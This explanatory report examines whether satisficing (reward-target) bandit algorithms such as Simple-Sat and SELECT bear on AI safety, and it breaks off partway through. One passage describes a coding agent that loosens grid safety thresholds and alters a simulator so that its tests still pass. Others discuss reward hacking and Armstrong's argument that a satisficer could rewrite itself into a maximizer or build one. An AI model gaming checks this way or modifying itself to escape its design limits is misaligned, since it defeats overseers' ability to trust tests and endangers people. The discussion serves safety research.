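# Whether sample-efficiency satisficing in bandits bears on AI safety

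## Bandits, reward targets and two meanings of satisficing

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Two groups of AI researchers use the idea for different reasons. Those who study how machines learn by trial and error give an algorithm a reward target so that it can stop experimenting sooner. Once it has found an option above the target, it need not find out whether a better one exists. AI safety researchers have proposed agents with a target in the hope that an agent built to reach a set amount of something will affect the world less drastically than one built to get as much as possible. The learning researchers have theorems and experiments, but it is not obvious that these bear on safety, since the two approaches may share little beyond the word and the use of a reward target.

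### The multi-armed bandit

Most of the learning results concern the multi-armed bandit, a model of repeated choice named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A learner has several options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed average that the learner does not know. In each round, the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward.

Suppose a company's support desk has four standard replies to the same complaint, and a program chooses which one each customer gets. The customer clicks "solved", for a reward of 1, or "not solved", for a reward of 0. In the long run, 60% of customers click "solved" after reply A, 70% after B, 80% after C and 100% after D, so the four replies, or arms, have average rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1. The program has to learn these averages from the clicks.

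If the program tries A and C once each, there is a 12% chance that A's customer clicks "solved" and C's does not. A program that always stuck with the better record would then choose A over C, even though A is the worse reply. So the program has to keep trying arms that look inferior (exploration) while mostly choosing the arm that looks best so far (exploitation). Some of the customers who get A during exploration would have been happier with another reply.

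### Standard regret and satisficing regret

Researchers score a learner by its regret. Write $r(X)$ for the average reward of arm $X$, $X_t$ for the arm that the learner picks in round $t$, $X^*$ for the best arm and $T$ for the number of rounds. Standard regret is

$$\text{Standard regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(X^*) - r(X_t)\,\big],$$

the total reward that the learner can expect to lose compared with always choosing the best arm. Only someone who already knows the averages can compute it, as Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, point out. It is a tool for analysing algorithms, and the learner never sees its own score.

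A target changes the score. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, call the target $S$ and define satisficing regret as

$$\text{Satisficing regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; S - r(X_t)\}\big].$$

Each round adds to satisficing regret the amount by which the chosen arm's average reward falls below the target. An arm whose average is at or above the target adds nothing, so an unlucky "not solved" after reply C adds no regret if C's average clears the target. With a target of 0.75, using each reply once adds the following regret:

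| Reply | Average reward | Standard regret per use | Satisficing regret per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

If the program sends A once, B once and C eight times over ten rounds, its standard regret is 0.4 + 0.3 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.3, and its satisficing regret is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. Another program that sends A, B and C once each and then D seven times has a standard regret of 0.9 and the same satisficing regret. If the first program keeps sending C and the second keeps sending D, then after 1,000 rounds the first has a standard regret of 200.3, while the satisficing regret of both is still 0.2. (Real runs need many more tries of A and B, because one click is weak evidence about an average.) Satisficing regret can level off like this only if at least one arm meets the target, in which case the bandit papers call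 the target "realizable".

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) uses the same name for a different definition. It also measures reward against a level somewhat below the best arm, but it leaves out the "max", so reward above the target, or overshoot, counts as a credit. Ignoring the paper's discount on later rounds, the two ten-round programs would score −0.2 and −1.6, which puts the program that found D 1.4 ahead, as on standard regret. The two measures differ by a constant, so they rank any two learners in the same order. The target makes the mathematics more convenient, but more reward is still always better. In the rest of this report, satisficing regret means the version of Feng and colleagues, in which overshoot earns no credit.

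### Simon's idea

The idea of satisficing comes from the economist Herbert Simon's work on human decision-making, which did not concern bandits or AI safety. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticized the model of a decision-maker who can value every possible outcome, rank all of them consistently and work out which action leads to the best. He saw no evidence that people do this when choices are complex, and proposed a simpler procedure. The decision-maker divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and takes it. In a rough trial on two chess positions, Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves allows about $10^{24}$ variations, but that a search for a clearly winning line could examine fewer than 100. He introduced the word "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", in a 1956 paper,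 where, as Reverdy and colleagues recount, he illustrated it with a mathematical model of foraging.

In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon considered the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, although any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. One reply was that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse $16,000 before knowing whether a better offer will come. Another was that dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation if extra money is worth less and less to the seller. Neither reply implies that $25,000 is a price to avoid, since the seller uses a target because information is scarce and calculation is hard.

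Later work has mostly kept to this question of performance. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than sixty years of research in economics, psychology and management and found two traditions. Studies of decisions under risk, where the decision-maker knows the probabilities, typically find satisficing inferior to optimizing, while studies of decisions under uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, find that it can be highly effective. Researchers in both traditions ask how well the satisficer does for itself, and bandit researchers ask much the same thing.

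### When to stop looking, and what to bring about

A bandit algorithm that uses a target to decide when to stop looking is called a good-enough learner here. Designers can also use a target to limit what an agent tries to bring about, and an agent given a target for that reason is called a restrained agent. *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a post from the SatisfIA research project, gives a simple example. The agent's task is to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given number, and a larger total is not better. At the support desk, an agent with that task and a target of 0.75 per customer could send B and C equally often, which gives 0.75 on average. Sending D to everyone would miss the target by more than sending B to everyone.

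An agent can satisfice in either sense without satisficing in the other, although both senses seem to describe an agent that does not try too hard.

Suppose first that a good-enough learner happens to start with D, and the first eleven customers all click "solved". An arm with an average of exactly 0.75 would produce such a run only about 4% of the time, so the learner now has decent evidence that D clears the target. It stops searching and sends D from then on. It has chosen the most extreme option available after almost no searching, and has incurred no regret of either kind.

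Suppose a restrained agent sends each of the four replies 1,000 times, learns their average rewards almost exactly, and then settles on C because C has the lowest average at or above 0.75. It searches as thoroughly as a maximizer, an agent that looks for the option with the highest expected reward, but its final choice is modest. The search alone adds 900 to its standard regret and 200 to its satisficing regret, and every later use of C adds another 0.2 to its standard regret.

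So low satisficing regret is not evidence of restraint. C and D both have zero regret, yet the difference between them is the only reason to want a restrained agent. Bandit results could still be relevant to safety, since less searching might reduce danger in some other way.

One way to tell which use a designer has in mind is to ask what they would do if trials had no downside. The designer of a good-enough learner would drop the target and take D, just as Simon's seller would take $25,000 if all the offers were available at once. The designer of a restrained agent would keep the target. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On Settling* makes a related point about ordinary searches. Someone looking for an apartment may stop on finding a place that meets their needs, or stop after a month and take the best place seen so far, and only the first of these is satisficing. The review warns against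 confusing the content of such a stopping rule with its rationale. In AI, the two designers can set the same reward target, such as 0.75, for unrelated reasons.

SatisfIA's researchers, who design agents around fixed goals they call aspirations, are aware of the ambiguity. Their glossary has a separate entry for "using aspirations as a means to maximize reward", which covers learning methods that adjust a target according to performance to guide the agent towards more and more reward. The entry contrasts this with aspirations as fixed goals, and adds that the project assumes no underlying utility function to be maximized. A good-enough learner with a fixed target does not fully fit either description. It does not raise its target to approach the maximum, but its target serves to save trials, and the algorithm does not avoid arms whose rewards exceed the target.

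### Measured reward and true reward

The usual reason for wanting an agent to pass up reward is that the reward might be wrong. The number that an agent observes is its measured reward. Its designers want the true reward, which they can rarely write down in full. The designers of the support program want customers' problems solved, but the measured reward is a count of clicks.

Suppose reply D gives customers little help but closes the chat window, and the software records "solved" whenever a window closes. D's measured reward is 1, and its true reward is perhaps 0.1. An option with a high measured reward and a low true one is an exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of reward hacking in current AI models, calls a measured reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the true reward's order of preference. The measured reward here fails that test because it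 moves D from last place to first. This definition suits maximizers better than agents with targets. If every measured reward were 0.1 too high, the order would survive and a maximizer would still choose correctly, but an agent with a target of 0.75 could accept an arm whose true reward is 0.7.

Goodhart's law is the usual shorthand for what goes wrong: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. ("Target" here means something to optimize, not the level $S$.) Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with exams. Exam results normally correlate with knowledge of the subject, and a student who works a little harder for the exam will usually learn more. But a student under enough pressure may cheat, which raises the mark without any learning. On this account, true reward rises with measured reward up to some point, then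 falls as measured reward keeps rising.

The fall is common but not inevitable. Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial decision problems, such as walks across a grid, and paired each true reward with measured rewards that differed from it by varying amounts. They then optimized the measured reward increasingly hard. Across 30,400 data points, true reward ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of cases. That figure depends on how they sampled the problems and is not an estimate for real systems. The form of the measurement error also matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which, as the error's tails grow heavier and very large errors become more frequent relative to large true values, hard optimization of the measured reward goes from useful to useless and then to harmful.

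Van Roy, who co-wrote the bandit paper with Russo, has since worked on this problem. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages drop, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get any change to the software accepted. Because causing this kind of damage takes skill, some researchers want to limit how far an agent pursues its measured reward, and a reward target is one possible limit.

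Researchers hold three views of what a reward target does. The first is that it speeds up learning and has no bearing on safety. The second is that a satisficer is as dangerous as a maximizer, because plenty of dangerous options also meet the target. The third is that a target can restrain an agent if its designers build the whole decision procedure around it. Researchers disagree about what happens when the measured reward is wrong and some arms are exploits, and about whether an agent that searches less also tries dangerous options less often. They also disagree about whether findings from bandits hold for agents that act over many steps, where one action changes which options come next. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, an account of the work that led up to SatisfIA, gives early reason to doubt that they do, since it reports promising preliminary results in bandits and poor ones in more complex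 settings.

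## The view that good-enough learning only speeds up the search

If a reward target only saves trials, it has little more to do with safety than a faster processor, because a good-enough learner seeks the same reward as a maximizer and only spends less time searching. The saving has been proved, but whether the learner also settles on an arm with a more modest reward than a maximizer's depends on how each algorithm chooses among the arms that meet the target.

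### Why a maximizer keeps paying for its search

A maximizer can never quite stop trying inferior arms. Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985 for learners that do well across a whole class of bandit problems. Reverdy and colleagues give the result in this form: over $T$ rounds, the expected number of times that the learner uses a suboptimal arm $i$ is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{D_i} + o(1)\right)\log T.$$

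Here $D_i$, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily one can tell arm $i$'s rewards from the best arm's, and the $o(1)$ term goes to zero as $T$ grows. If each arm's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $D_i$ is the squared gap between the two arms' average rewards, divided by $2\sigma^2$. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of tries.

The logarithm comes from the need to guard against bad luck. Suppose a maximizer at the support desk has been using reply D, and reply A did badly in a few early tries. A may have been unlucky. If the learner drops A for good after a fixed number of tries, it runs a small, fixed risk of dropping the best arm and losing reward in every remaining round, so its expected loss grows in proportion to $T$. To prevent this, the learner must reduce the risk to about $1/T$. The chance of a misleading run of results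 shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, so this takes a number of tries proportional to $\log T$.

With clicks as rewards, the theorem places no constraint on the support desk example, because no arm can beat D's average of 1. If customers instead give scores that scatter around the same four averages with a standard deviation of 1, then, to leading order, a maximizer must use A about 170 times, B about 310 times and C about 690 times in a million rounds, and one and a half times as often in a billion. With a target of 0.75, the uses of A and B add about 41 to its satisficing regret in the first million rounds, and the total keeps rising. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, point out that standard algorithms, such as UCB1, which always picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, have this problem even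 when a good enough arm exists.

### How a target lets the cost level off

Michel and colleagues show that a simple rule avoids the growth. Their algorithm, Simple-Sat, tries each arm once. From then on, it uses the arm with the highest average so far if that average is at or above the target $S$, and otherwise picks an arm at random.

Take an arm whose true average falls short of the target by $d$. For Simple-Sat to prefer this arm, the arm's average so far must be at least $d$ too high. After $n$ tries, the probability of that is at most $e^{-nd^2/2}$ (for noise like that of the customers' scores). Adding up these probabilities over every possible $n$, however large, gives at most $2/d^2$. So the learner makes this mistake only a limited number of times on average, and the limit does not depend on how long it runs. A similar sum covers the rounds in which the best arm has had bad luck and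 the learner is picking at random. Writing $r^*$ for the best arm's average and $d_i$ for the shortfall of arm $i$, the satisficing regret is at most

$$\sum_{i:\,d_i>0}\left(d_i+\frac{2}{d_i}+\frac{2d_i}{(r^*-S)^2}\right).$$

For the support desk with a target of 0.75, this comes to about 60. Most of it is due to B, which is only 0.05 below the target and so is hard to distinguish from a satisfactory arm.

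On these figures, the maximizer's regret is 41 after a million rounds and passes the satisficer's ceiling of 60 only after some 500 million. But that ceiling is a worst-case guarantee, and in experiments the satisficer's advantage shows much earlier. Michel and colleagues ran a more elaborate version of their algorithm, Sat-UCB, on 20 arms with averages from 0 to 0.95 and a target of 0.8. Its satisficing regret levelled off, while that of UCB1 and the other existing algorithms they tested kept growing.

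A maximizer that is using D can find out whether A is better only by trying A more. A good-enough learner needs to know only whether D is above 0.75, and each further use of D gives it evidence about that, so continuing to use a bad arm exposes the mistake. The learner does have to keep checking, because, as Michel and colleagues note, one that picks an arm after a trial period and never reconsiders will sometimes be stuck with a bad one, and its expected regret then grows in proportion to $T$. They also note that in the worst case a satisficer still has to explore every arm, which matters if a single trial can do harm.

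Reverdy and colleagues had earlier studied a learner with a target for an arm's average reward and a required level of confidence that the arm meets it. They claimed that satisficing regret must grow with $\log T$ if the learner requires certainty, a claim that Michel and colleagues later corrected. Reverdy and colleagues derived it from a known result about learners that pick several arms in each round and must find all of the $k$ best arms. That result does not apply to a satisficer, which needs only one arm above the target.

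Reverdy and colleagues found that regret can stay bounded for a learner that settles for, say, 95% confidence that an option meets the target. This is partly because their definition of regret is lenient. Once the learner is 95% sure that B meets the target, using B adds no regret, even though B's true average is 0.7. Under Michel and colleagues' definition, each use of B would still add 0.05.

Reverdy and colleagues begin with two reasons for not maximizing an objective: it may be poorly defined, or maximizing it may be intractable or take too many resources. The first is close to the reason safety researchers give. The theorems, however, concern how much learning is needed and assume that the reward correctly represents the objective. Their engineering example also concerns speed. Other researchers had built robots that adapt to damage such as a failed actuator. The robots searched for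 a control policy above a set performance level because finding the best one would have taken longer.

One variant in the same paper adds a kind of caution. It applies the target to each round's reward instead of the long-run average, so it favours reliable arms. With a target of 0.75, an arm with an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 beats one with an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1, because it meets the target in more rounds. But between two equally variable arms, the learner still ranks the one with the higher average first.

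### When the best arm is not worth finding

Russo and Van Roy argue for good-enough learning in problems with very many arms and limited time. In their simplest example there are $K$ arms, whose average rewards are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Rewards are observed without noise, so one try reveals an arm's average reward exactly. No algorithm can be expected to find the best arm in much fewer than $K$ tries. But a learner that tries arms in order will find one within 0.05 of the maximum after about 20 tries, whether $K$ is a thousand or a billion.

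Thompson sampling, a popular maximizing algorithm, does badly when there are a huge number of arms. It picks each arm with the probability that this arm is the best one, given the evidence so far. The best arm is almost surely one it has not tried, so it keeps trying new arms and almost never returns to a good one. Russo and Van Roy propose a satisficing version that settles for the first arm within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

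The comparison between ordinary Thompson sampling and the satisficing version uses discounted regret, in which each round counts $\alpha$ times as much as the one before. As $K$ grows, the regret of ordinary Thompson sampling approaches $1/(2(1-\alpha))$, while the satisficing version, with a suitable tolerance, stays below $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 0.9999$, a horizon of about 10,000 rounds, ordinary Thompson sampling's regret approaches 5,000 and the satisficing version's stays below 100.

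Russo and Van Roy also measure the saving in bits of information. Specifying the best of a million arms takes about 20 bits, while specifying the first arm within 0.05 of the maximum takes about 5.7, a figure that hardly changes with more arms. Satisficing also helps in a less artificial problem, in which a website chooses among advertisements that share features such as product category. In a simulation with 400 advertisements and 50 rounds, the satisficing version of Thompson sampling earned an average reward of 1.21 per round, against 0.67 for the ordinary version.

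The strongest argument for good-enough learning as a practical method is probably that it saves time. Russo and Van Roy still count more reward as better, so they would have no reason to prefer a satisfactory arm to the best one if the learner could see every arm's average reward at once.

### How SELECT works

Simple-Sat suits a short list of arms. With thousands of arms, or a continuous range such as every possible price, picking at random until one meets the target wastes many rounds. The guarantee also fails, because a continuous range can contain arms that fall short of the target by arbitrarily small amounts, so the term $2/d_i$ can grow without limit. SELECT, which Feng and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, avoids both problems by using an existing regret-minimizing algorithm, which is a maximizer.

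SELECT runs in stages that get longer and longer. With a finite number of arms, stage $i$ goes as follows:

1. Run the maximizer for $4^i$ rounds and record which arms it uses.
2. Pick one of those rounds at random. The arm that the maximizer used in that round becomes the candidate, so an arm that it used often is more likely to be chosen.
3. Use the candidate for another $4^i$ rounds, whatever the results.
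4. Compute a lower confidence bound for the candidate, which is its average over its $n$ uses since step 3 began, minus $\sqrt{4\log n/n}$. As long as the bound is at or above $S$, keep using the candidate and updating the bound. If the bound falls below $S$, start the next stage.

Step 3 adds rounds because the confidence bound is very conservative when data are scarce, and SELECT would otherwise reject good candidates along with bad ones. Once there are enough data, the conservative bound is useful because SELECT then drops an unsatisfactory candidate after about one more round on average. A test based on the plain average could keep an arm just below the target for a long time.

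Satisficing regret stays constant even though each stage can add up to about twice as much regret as the one before. Once the stages are long enough to detect the gap between $r^*$ and $S$, each has at most a one-in-four chance of ending and making another necessary. From then on, the regret a stage can add roughly doubles each time, but the chance of reaching that stage falls by at least a factor of four, so the expected total is finite.

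For $K$ arms and a reachable target, Feng and colleagues prove that the satisficing regret is at most of order

$$\frac{K}{r^*-S},$$

up to logarithmic factors. (For short runs, a bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ may be lower.) They also show that for any algorithm and any gap there is a problem with just two arms in which the satisficing regret is at least of order $1/(r^*-S)$, so other algorithms cannot do much better in general. At the support desk, $K/(r^*-S)$ is 16 for a target of 0.75, 57 for a target of 0.93 and 400 for a target of 0.99. Accepting a little less than the best can make the search far cheaper.

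The gap in this formula is the distance from the target to the best arm, regardless of how good the other satisfactory arms are. This is odd for a learner that is supposed to be indifferent to everything above the target. If C and D both clear 0.75, it shouldn't matter how good D is. It matters because of how SELECT searches, which Feng and colleagues summarize in their conference slides as "Search for a good choice as if searching for the best."

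### Which arm the learner settles on

C and D count the same for satisficing regret, but SELECT's procedure is not neutral between them. Its candidates come from a maximizer, which uses D more and more as the stages get longer. The test in step 4 also favours D, which can be seen by working out how high a candidate's average must be to pass when the target is 0.75:

| Stage | Uses of the candidate before the test | Average needed to pass |
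|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 0.80 |

D, with a true average of 1, will normally pass from stage 5 on, which begins after about 700 rounds. C, with a true average of 0.8, is unlikely to pass before stage 7, which begins after about 11,000. By then SELECT has had two stages in which to pick D, so it will usually have settled on D. A large margin above the target is easier to verify than a small one. Exceeding the target doesn't improve the score, but it helps an arm pass the test, and it would help D just as much if D were an exploit.

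The algorithms of Michel and colleagues show the same tendency, but more weakly. Once any arm's average so far reaches the target, Simple-Sat uses the arm with the highest average. If D's first score happens to be poor, Simple-Sat may accidentally settle on C, the more modest arm, for good, since D's estimate changes only when D is used again. Sat-UCB can use any arm whose average so far is at or above the target. The version that worked best in the experiments picks the arm with the largest share of its confidence interval above the target, which again favours arms that exceed the target by a comfortable margin.

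One point against the view that satisficing guarantees have no bearing on restraint is that the bound for Sat-UCB holds however the algorithm chooses among the arms that seem to meet the target. A designer could have it choose the one with the lowest average reward so far and keep the same guarantee. So restraint need not increase satisficing regret, at least as far as this bound goes. But the restraint would come entirely from the added rule, and the theorem gives no reason to add it.

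The experiments with SELECT provide only limited evidence about this view. In one of them, Feng and colleagues used four arms with averages of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, the same as the support desk's, and set the target at 0.93. They ran each algorithm for up to 5,000 rounds and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The satisficing regret of SELECT, Sat-UCB and a variant called Sat-UCB+ levelled off, and all three had less of it than Thompson sampling. But only the best arm meets a target of 0.93, so a satisficer can succeed only by settling on the best arm, as a maximizer would.

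SELECT even does so better than a maximizer can. Each use of A, B or C adds at least 0.13 to satisficing regret, and standard regret is never more than about 1.5 times as large, so if satisficing regret levels off, standard regret does too. Lai and Robbins's theorem shows that standard regret can't level off for a learner that does well on every problem of this kind. The theorem doesn't apply to SELECT, because SELECT does not do well on every problem. If A's average were really 1.2, SELECT could stay with D forever and lose 0.2 in every round. When only one arm meets the target of 0.93, the target works as a hint about which arm is best.

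Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, use the target in this way. Their rule reliably finds an arm above the target, and its standard regret stays finite if the target lies between the averages of the best and second-best arms. They call such a target optimal and suggest future work on an algorithm that learns where to set it. They also note that a learner can use targets to find the best arm. If it succeeds at one target and fails at a higher one, the best average lies between the two, and further trials can narrow the interval. Because this procedure searches for the best arm, it would not help a designer who wanted a restrained agent.

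Another of SELECT's experiments leaves much more room to settle below the peak. The arms are all the numbers $x$ from 0 to 1, and the average reward is $1 - 16(x-0.25)^2$, which peaks at 1 when $x = 0.25$. With a target of 0.3, every arm from about 0.04 to 0.46 is satisfactory. SELECT found satisfactory arms faster than the maximizing algorithm it was built on and had less satisficing regret, but satisficing regret is the same for every arm in that range. The confidence test suggests that SELECT often settled near the peak. After 64 uses, a candidate arm needs an observed average of about 0.81 to pass, and only arms from about 0.14 to 0.36 have a true average that high.

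In a third experiment, the arms are the points of a square, and the reward is highest on a small disc. About 6% of the square meets the target reward of 0.5, and a learner that picked one of these points at random would get the maximum reward of 1 roughly three-fifths of the time.

In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026) extend the problem to limited resources, such as the computing budget of a cloud service that must meet an availability standard. The learner now chooses a mixture of arms. They make the link to maximizing explicit, explaining that as the stages get longer, the candidate's expected reward converges to the best that the budget allows. The algorithm can turn down a high reward if the candidate uses too much of a resource, but the reward target plays no part in that decision.

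The same paper shows that low satisficing regret can sometimes be harder to achieve than low standard regret. Without resource limits, satisficing regret never exceeds standard regret when the target is reachable, so a good maximizer is also a fairly good satisficer. This can fail when there is a budget. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of a resource, another gives nothing and uses nothing, and there are enough units for half of the rounds. A learner that alternates between the two arms earns the highest possible total reward, so its standard regret is zero. But with a target of 0.25, it falls short in every other round, and its satisficing regret is $T/8$. Meeting the target here requires steady rewards, which maximizing the total does not ensure, but it does not require accepting less reward.

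### When rewards change

The constant bound is the main achievement of this literature, but it depends on the arms' averages staying fixed. In *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) let the averages change at times the learner does not know, though some arm always exceeds the target. They prove that with $L \geq 2$ periods of fixed averages, satisficing regret must in general grow like $L \log T$, so a single change is enough to bring back logarithmic growth.

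Zhang and colleagues' hardest cases involve two arms, one a little above the target and the other equally far below, which swap places at each change. A change could come at almost any time, so the learner needs more information to locate it in a longer run. They show that getting this information requires playing the bad arm for some rounds. They also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It goes through the arms in turn until the lower confidence bound of one of them reaches the target, then stays with that arm until recent results show that it has dropped below the target.

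This algorithm does not contain a maximizer, but it will still nearly always confirm the top arm, D, first. The number of tries it needs to confirm that an arm meets the target is proportional to one over the squared margin. With a target of 0.75, D's margin is five times C's, so C needs about 25 times as many tries, and the search gives both arms equal numbers of tries.

If some arm stays above the target throughout and no satisfactory arm ever becomes unsatisfactory, Zhang and colleagues show that Simple-Sat still has constant satisficing regret, however often the averages change. In other changing environments, a good-enough learner has to be ready to start searching again, and it loses much of its theoretical advantage over a maximizer.

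### When the target is out of reach

If no arm meets the target, satisficing regret grows in proportion to $T$ whatever the learner does. Bandit researchers then use standard regret, which measures how far the learner falls short of the best arm. Sat-UCB and SELECT both become maximizers in this case. Sat-UCB switches to UCB1 when even the optimistic estimates fall below the target. SELECT keeps rejecting candidates and returning to its maximizer for longer and longer runs. Feng and colleagues tested this with a target of 1.5, although no arm in their experiments averaged above 1. In the four-arm problem, SELECT's standard regret was about the same as that of Thompson sampling, the maximizer it used.

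*Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) contains a similar result for wireless networks, where the learner assigns settings to several users and the target is an average throughput. If the target is out of reach, the expected number of rounds the learner spends outside its maximizing routine is finite. Its standard regret grows at most like $(\log T)^2$, somewhat faster than the $\log T$ of a good maximizer, because it starts the routine from scratch each time.

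This fallback makes sense if the target was meant to save time. When the target is out of reach, there is no time to save, so the learner gets as much reward as it can. It also means that a designer who sets the target slightly too high unintentionally creates a maximizer.

Not every good-enough learner behaves like this. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study Risk-sensitive Satisficing, the rule that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi analysed. It values each arm by multiplying the arm's share of all tries so far by its average reward minus the target. When some arm is above the target, the rule favours arms it has tried often. When every arm is below, it favours arms it has tried rarely, because a small share makes the shortfall count for less. Shinriki and colleagues show that this amounts to treating the target as a prior guess about every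 arm. If the learner neglects an arm, its estimate for that arm drifts back towards the target, even though it keeps all its data.

With an unreachable target, the rule therefore does not turn into a maximizer, but it keeps trying every option forever, including bad ones. If the target at the support desk were 1.1, the learner would in the long run give about 56% of customers reply D, 19% C, 14% B and 11% A, and its standard regret would keep growing by about 0.12 per round. Shinriki and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of eight arms with random average rewards. When they set the target at 1.0, the highest possible reward, standard regret rose in a straight line.

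Shinriki and colleagues score all their satisficers by standard regret, partly to compare them with Thompson sampling. A learner that stays with C when D is available therefore scores badly, whatever its target. If a target is unreachable, their method lowers it. In the simulations with a target of 1.0, the learner with an adjustable target had less regret than both the fixed-target version and Sat-UCB+. As evidence builds up, the target falls towards the best average seen so far, but never below it, and the learner ends up choosing the best arm.

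## The view that satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers

SELECT's designers programmed it to become a maximizer when its target is out of reach. Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a more capable agent might make this change by itself, even with a target it could reach. His argument requires an agent that can rewrite its own program or build other agents, not just choose among fixed arms.

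### Becoming a maximizer to reach a target

Armstrong's satisficer has a utility function, such as the number of paperclips it makes, and a target for its expected utility. With a target of 9, it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximizer would keep making more. If its utility had an upper limit, it would instead keep recounting its paperclips to become more certain of how many it had. Armstrong granted that stopping early makes a satisficer attractive in theory.

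His argument against it starts from an inequality. If $U$ is the utility function, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximizer of } U \text{ exists}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer for } U \text{ exists}].$$

A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while an otherwise identical satisficer sometimes takes a different one, so the satisficer can't do better. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximizers.) If the satisficer has a plan that would reach its target, it could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer, which would carry out that plan or a better one. When the plan is complicated and rewriting its own program is simple, the rewrite is easier. Armstrong concluded that, unless programmers ban every variant of this self-rewriting, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

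The inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer. It does not show that a satisficer would choose to, since nothing in the definition makes it prefer easy routes to hard ones. A commenter called BruceyB strengthened the argument with a case in which the satisficer has to change. Sally, whose target is 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. Before the toss, Sally works out what she can expect:

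$$\text{as a satisficer: } \tfrac12 \cdot 8 + \tfrac12 \cdot 9 = 8.5, \qquad \text{as a maximizer: } \tfrac12 \cdot 8 + \tfrac12 \cdot 10 = 9.$$

As a satisficer, she would accept the 9 paperclips because they meet her target. But before the show starts, the prospect of accepting them lowers her expectation below the target, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer. Armstrong liked the example and added a mention of it to his post.

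The example proves less than it seems to, because Sally's target of 9 paperclips is the most anyone can expect from this game, and only the best strategy reaches it. SELECT was in the same position in the experiment with a target of 0.93, which only the best arm met. With a target of 8.5, Sally could stay as she is. Even with a target of 9, she could avoid becoming a maximizer by raising her target to 10, which would make her refuse the first offer and accept the second.

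Other commenters doubted that Sally had to rewrite anything. If she chose a whole strategy in advance and stuck to it, she could refuse the first offer. Armstrong agreed, but took this as further support for his view, because a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would already behave like a maximizer. That is true in this game, but as one commenter replied, when several strategies reach the target, such an agent can still choose among them as it did before.

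A satisficer that cannot modify itself might still build a maximizer, for instance a machine that gathers resources for it. The machine may keep going after the satisficer has reached its target and stopped. This version of the argument seems stronger, since it needs neither self-modification nor a carefully chosen target. SELECT does something similar on a small scale, because it finds its candidates by running a maximizing algorithm. But SELECT stops that algorithm after a set number of rounds, and the algorithm can only choose among the same arms as SELECT itself. Building a maximizer is dangerous if the maximizer has more freedom than that and nothing stops it. A satisficer can also reach its target without a maximizer. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues does so by going through the arms in turn.

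### What the target applies to

One objection is that a satisficer whose expected utility is already above its target has no reason to become a maximizer. Armstrong answered that remaining a satisficer will not always be enough to meet the target. If it were, the agent would be content to stay as it was forever and never get anything done. But in many situations the agent can reach its target by ordinary means, and there the argument shows only that nothing rules out becoming a maximizer.

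A designer could require a satisficer to keep its expected utility above the target in future, which would count against handing control to a reckless successor. Armstrong tried to design an agent like this and could not get it to work. Once the agent reached the target, it could blind itself or switch itself off. No new information would then arrive, so its expected utility could never fall.

Other commenters thought that Armstrong had put the target in the wrong place. It can apply to expected utility, or it can be part of the utility function. For a target of 9 paperclips, the two versions are

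$$\min\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{paperclips}],\, 9\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\text{paperclips},\, 9)\big].$$

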